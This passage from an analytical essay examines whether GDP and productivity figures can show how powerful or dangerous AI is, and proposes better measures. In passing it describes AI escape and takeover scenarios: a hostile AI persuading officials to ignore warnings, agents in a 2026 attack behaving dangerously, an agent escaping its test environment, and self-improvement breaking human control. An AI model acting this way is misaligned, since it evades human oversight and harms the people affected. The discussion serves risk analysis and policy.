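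Companies have weak incentives to provide either one. Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory expects its rivals to race whatever it does, so it may as well race too. A company that moves its best engineers from capabilities to safety also slows its own frontier research a little, and the analyst should count that as a cost of delay. The same is true of the tax on AI chips that Jones suggests to fund safety research, because it would make training new models more expensive.

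## Using productivity figures as evidence of how powerful AI is

People debating whether to slow AI also use economic statistics as evidence of what AI can do. Someone who sees US productivity growing at about its long-run average may conclude that AI is a modest technology and therefore can't be very dangerous.

If the figures lag behind AI's abilities, this person underestimates both the benefits of AI and the urgency of making it safe. Correcting the mistake raises both sides of the cost-benefit comparison, so it could make a slowdown look better or worse. Suppose an analyst thinks a one-year delay would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk of a catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points. At $3,400 trillion for the loss of every American life, the cut is worth $1.02 trillion, and the delay barely passes. Then she learns that AI is more powerful than she thought:

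| Revised estimate, $ trillions | Gain from delay | Cost of delay | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1.02 | 1.0 | Barely |
| Cost and risk reduction both triple | 3.06 | 3.0 | Barely |
| Cost triples, risk reduction doubles | 2.04 | 3.0 | No |
| Cost doubles, risk reduction triples | 3.06 | 2.0 | Yes |

More powerful AI usually strengthens the case for safety investment, which need not delay the benefits.

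### GDP as a warning sign

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that economic growth is a poor warning sign of the event he cares most about, the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. New AI capabilities could cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two may require different capabilities and take different amounts of time. He thinks the point of no return will probably come before growth speeds up.

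To speed up the world economy, companies would have to design and test new products, build factories and get past regulators. A hostile AI might only have to persuade officials to keep ignoring the people who warn about it. Governments might also keep their best AI secret, so it would add little to growth. A later forum post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, considers the possibility that governments will stop even strong AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine.

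GDP might also show little sign of a powerful AI's abilities while the AI is too expensive for most work. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs $1 million a day to run. A political faction might pay that for a brilliant strategist, but no company would pay it to replace an office worker. If the price of a given level of performance falls 16-fold a year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate, the AI would cost about $240 a day after three years, roughly what an office worker earns. At the 40% yearly fall in Zhu's price index, reaching that cost would take about 16 years.

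Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as his historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not speed up much until around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post replied that growth was already picking up by 1700, and that data on individual countries would be more reliable than a world total. Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced countries' GDP is a better measure, since growth should accelerate there first, but thought most of his argument still held. He also warned against relying heavily on one historical analogy.

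The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He has proposed defining a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano thinks companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they could deploy a model widely before a much better one exists. This is plausible for software, but less so for anything that needs a new factory or a clinical trial.

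The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence for Kokotajlo's view, because OpenAI's agents behaved dangerously in a quarter when productivity growth was ordinary. But people kept control, so the attack does not show that they could lose it before growth accelerates.

In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that people who work in AI cannot reconcile what the technology can do with how normal the economy looks. He compares them to a film audience that knows there is a shark in the water. A reader replied that GDP is a trailing indicator, which shows damage only after it has happened. The reader considers GDP useful because it shows whether a predicted transformation is actually happening.

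### How much flat productivity should change a belief

An observation is strong evidence only if it is much more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose an analyst gives equal odds to two possibilities: AI is weak, or AI is strong but companies are slow to adopt it. Productivity that grows at its usual rate, which we can call flat, has a 95% chance of occurring if AI is weak and a 90% chance if it is strong. By Bayes' rule, after seeing flat productivity, her probability that AI is strong should be:

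(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 48.6%

Her belief in strong AI falls by only 1.4 percentage points, and even the direction of the change is uncertain. If companies need time to retrain and reorganise after adopting strong AI, as in the productivity J-curve, flat figures could be slightly more likely when AI is strong.

The figures are more informative about fast adoption. Suppose she now adds a 10% chance that AI is strong and companies are adopting it quickly, in which case flat productivity is only 20% likely:

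| Explanation | Belief beforehand | Chance of flat productivity | Belief if productivity is flat | Belief if it accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 50% | 95% | 56% | 17% |
| Strong AI, slow adoption | 40% | 90% | 42% | 28% |
| Strong AI, fast adoption | 10% | 20% | 2% | 55% |

Flat productivity nearly rules out fast adoption, but it is only weak evidence against strong AI, lowering its total probability from 50% to 44%. An acceleration in productivity would be good evidence for strong AI, raising that probability to 83%.

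The longer productivity figures show no gain from AI, the stronger the evidence that AI is weak. Suppose ten years without a gain had a 90% chance if AI were weak and a 30% chance if it were strong but slowly adopted. An analyst who started with equal odds would then put 75% on weak AI after seeing those ten years. Counting each quarter as independent evidence would overstate the case, because whatever slows adoption in one quarter is likely to slow it in the next.

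### The risk of planning too late

A finance ministry that takes flat productivity as proof that AI is weak could also be badly prepared for its effects. Most rich countries rely heavily on wage taxes. Suppose a government raises $3 trillion a year from these taxes, and there is a 10% chance that AI will cut that revenue by a fifth within ten years. The expected loss is $60 billion a year. If the ministry puts the chance at 1%, it will plan for a loss of only $6 billion a year.

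Korinek and McKelvey call this kind of problem a policy gap. They argue that governments should track how much AI the economy can produce as well as what AI companies earn, because capacity is growing much faster than revenue. A government that wants to tax computing power or AI services also needs to know the size of the tax base, which official statistics can't yet provide.

Central banks have a similar problem. They use the national accounts to estimate the interest rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps. AI investment probably pushes that rate up by competing for electricity, equipment and skilled workers, but this effect may appear weakly and late in the statistics. If AI then became good enough to replace many workers, growth could jump before the central bank had adjusted.

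The argument supports contingency planning more than it supports any particular forecast. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates of quality-adjusted growth depend on benchmarks, and they acknowledge that benchmark scores may not translate into economic value. A ministry that assumed the economy would soon follow those estimates could make as large a mistake as one that looked only at GDP. But drafting a replacement for wage taxes takes few resources, even if the government never needs it.

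### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers have to invent new methods, companies have to turn them into products, and people and organisations have to learn to use them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so faster research does not necessarily speed up the other stages.

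On this view, small economic effects are somewhat reassuring. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society has time to respond as AI spreads. The guide also points out that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology were remarkably accurate, but his predictions about its social effects were not. Someone who forecasts AI capabilities well may therefore still forecast their social effects poorly.

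Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks encourage people to confuse the two. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but according to *AI as Normal Technology* this reveals little about whether it can practise law. The exam mostly tests subject knowledge, which language models are good at, and puts too little weight on practical skills that are harder to test. Wide access to a model also doesn't mean wide use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

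Newer data also show a gap between benchmarks and real work. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of this length with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences in method may explain part of the gap. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the internal tasks were impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies.

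In a September 2026 note, Narayanan makes a similar point about programming. Many companies now use AI to write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects that even if AI could do every task people can specify, people would still do the work that connects those tasks.

This is a strong argument against treating high benchmark scores as proof of an imminent economic boom. It is less convincing as an argument about danger, because some dangers don't require AI to be widely adopted. The attack on Hugging Face did not depend on hospitals or insurers adopting OpenAI's agents. An agent that succeeds only one time in five would be a poor employee, but it can do serious harm if it can keep attempting break-ins.

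Narayanan and Kapoor's recent statements allow for this. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan said the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In his September note, he warned that fully automated recursive self-improvement could break human control, and suggested that regulating this process may be more useful than limiting computing power. He still doubts that it would lead to superintelligence, because of bottlenecks outside the laboratory.

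Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree about how likely this danger is, but GDP would be a poor test of it on either view, because a laboratory could automate its own research before the rest of the economy changed.

The normal-technology view does not settle whether to slow down. If slow adoption is what limits AI's effects, a short delay in frontier development gives up little, but society also needs the delay less, because the changes it must prepare for will take decades anyway. The 2025 essay warns that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake. They are founding a research organisation, STABL, to study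 AI's progress and the obstacles to using it well.

### What to measure instead

Other measures would give a more direct view of AI's benefits and dangers:

| Measure | What it would show | What it could change in a decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI satellite account | AI spending, output and investment in one place | Tax forecasts and estimates of what a slowdown costs |
| Compute use | How much computing goes to customers, capabilities and safety | Whether a limit on research is working, and how much it frees for customers |
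| Fixed-capability prices | How fast a given ability becomes cheaper | When to expect wide use, by companies or by criminals |
| Repeated surplus surveys | What users gain as models improve | The unmeasured part of the cost of delay |
| Incident and near-miss records | How often AI systems behave dangerously | The estimated risk, and how urgent it is to reduce it |

A satellite account would bring together AI activity that the national accounts record separately under cloud computing, software and professional services. But it would be almost no help in judging how dangerous AI is, because a dollar of computing counts the same whether it runs a translation service or an agent trying to escape its test environment.

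Korinek and McKelvey assume that AI computing is split evenly between serving users and research. Data on compute use would replace that assumption. If only a quarter of AI computing served users, their estimate of AI services in 2025 would fall from $164 billion to $82 billion. In that case, a limit on research could free much more computing for customers. The audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would include the actual split, along with the shares of computing used for safeguards and left idle.

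Fixed-capability prices matter for harms as well as benefits. If the price of a given ability falls 16-fold in a year, a cyberattack that needs $16,000 of AI computing this year will need only $1,000 next year. A regulator could use these prices to estimate how long defenders have before many more attackers can afford the same tools.

The chatbot surveys would be more useful for this decision if researchers asked users about improvements, for example how much money they would accept to go back to last year's best model for a month. The answer would be closer to the value of a year of frontier progress than the amount people want for giving up AI altogether.

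Incident records could shift beliefs about danger much more than productivity figures do. Suppose serious near misses happen once a year on average if companies control their agents well, and five times a year if they don't. Four near misses in one year would be about 11 times as likely under poor control, and would raise an analyst's belief in poor control from 50% to 92%. But this works only if companies report consistently. A company that looks harder for problems will find more, so the records should also include how many agents were running and how closely they were monitored.

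Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring companies to promptly report safety incidents in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Outside evaluators also need the freedom to publish what they find. Naam complains that when METR concluded that Anthropic's models were speeding up AI progress, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

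Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and government minister, argues more broadly for tracking danger alongside output. In a May 2026 speech quoted in Import AI, he said that a society that doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has made a much worse bargain than its national accounts suggest.

### What statistical agencies have done

The US national accounts still have no line for AI, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (2026). BEA economists estimated AI's effects indirectly from industry data. Using their main model, they found that AI raised productivity and reduced the inputs industries needed. The results were less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

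The agency has also worked on measuring the production of AI. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) explain how GDP currently counts AI software and outline a satellite account for it. BEA director Vipin Arora described in a June 2026 blog post how statistical agencies are trying to measure AI and its effects on workers and productivity.

Business surveys provide earlier signals than GDP. A BEA working paper from July compared how many companies expected to use AI within six months with how many later did. In the third quarter of 2023, companies' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by over 25%, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. By late 2025 the forecasts had become accurate. Just over 20% of companies expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were.

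Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, argues that researchers need much more detail about which firms and workers use AI and what they do with it. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index that would combine official surveys with AI providers' usage data, by sector and region. It also calls for a task force across government agencies and standards that would make different companies' usage figures comparable.

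The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts treats AI as a type of software and recommends that countries show it separately. It also counts data as an asset that businesses produce. These changes will make investment in AI easier to see, but they won't add consumer surplus to headline GDP. Most countries that adopt the new rules will do so around 2029 or 2030. Korinek and McKelvey point out that an earlier reform, counting research and development as investment, took decades to be adopted after it was proposed.
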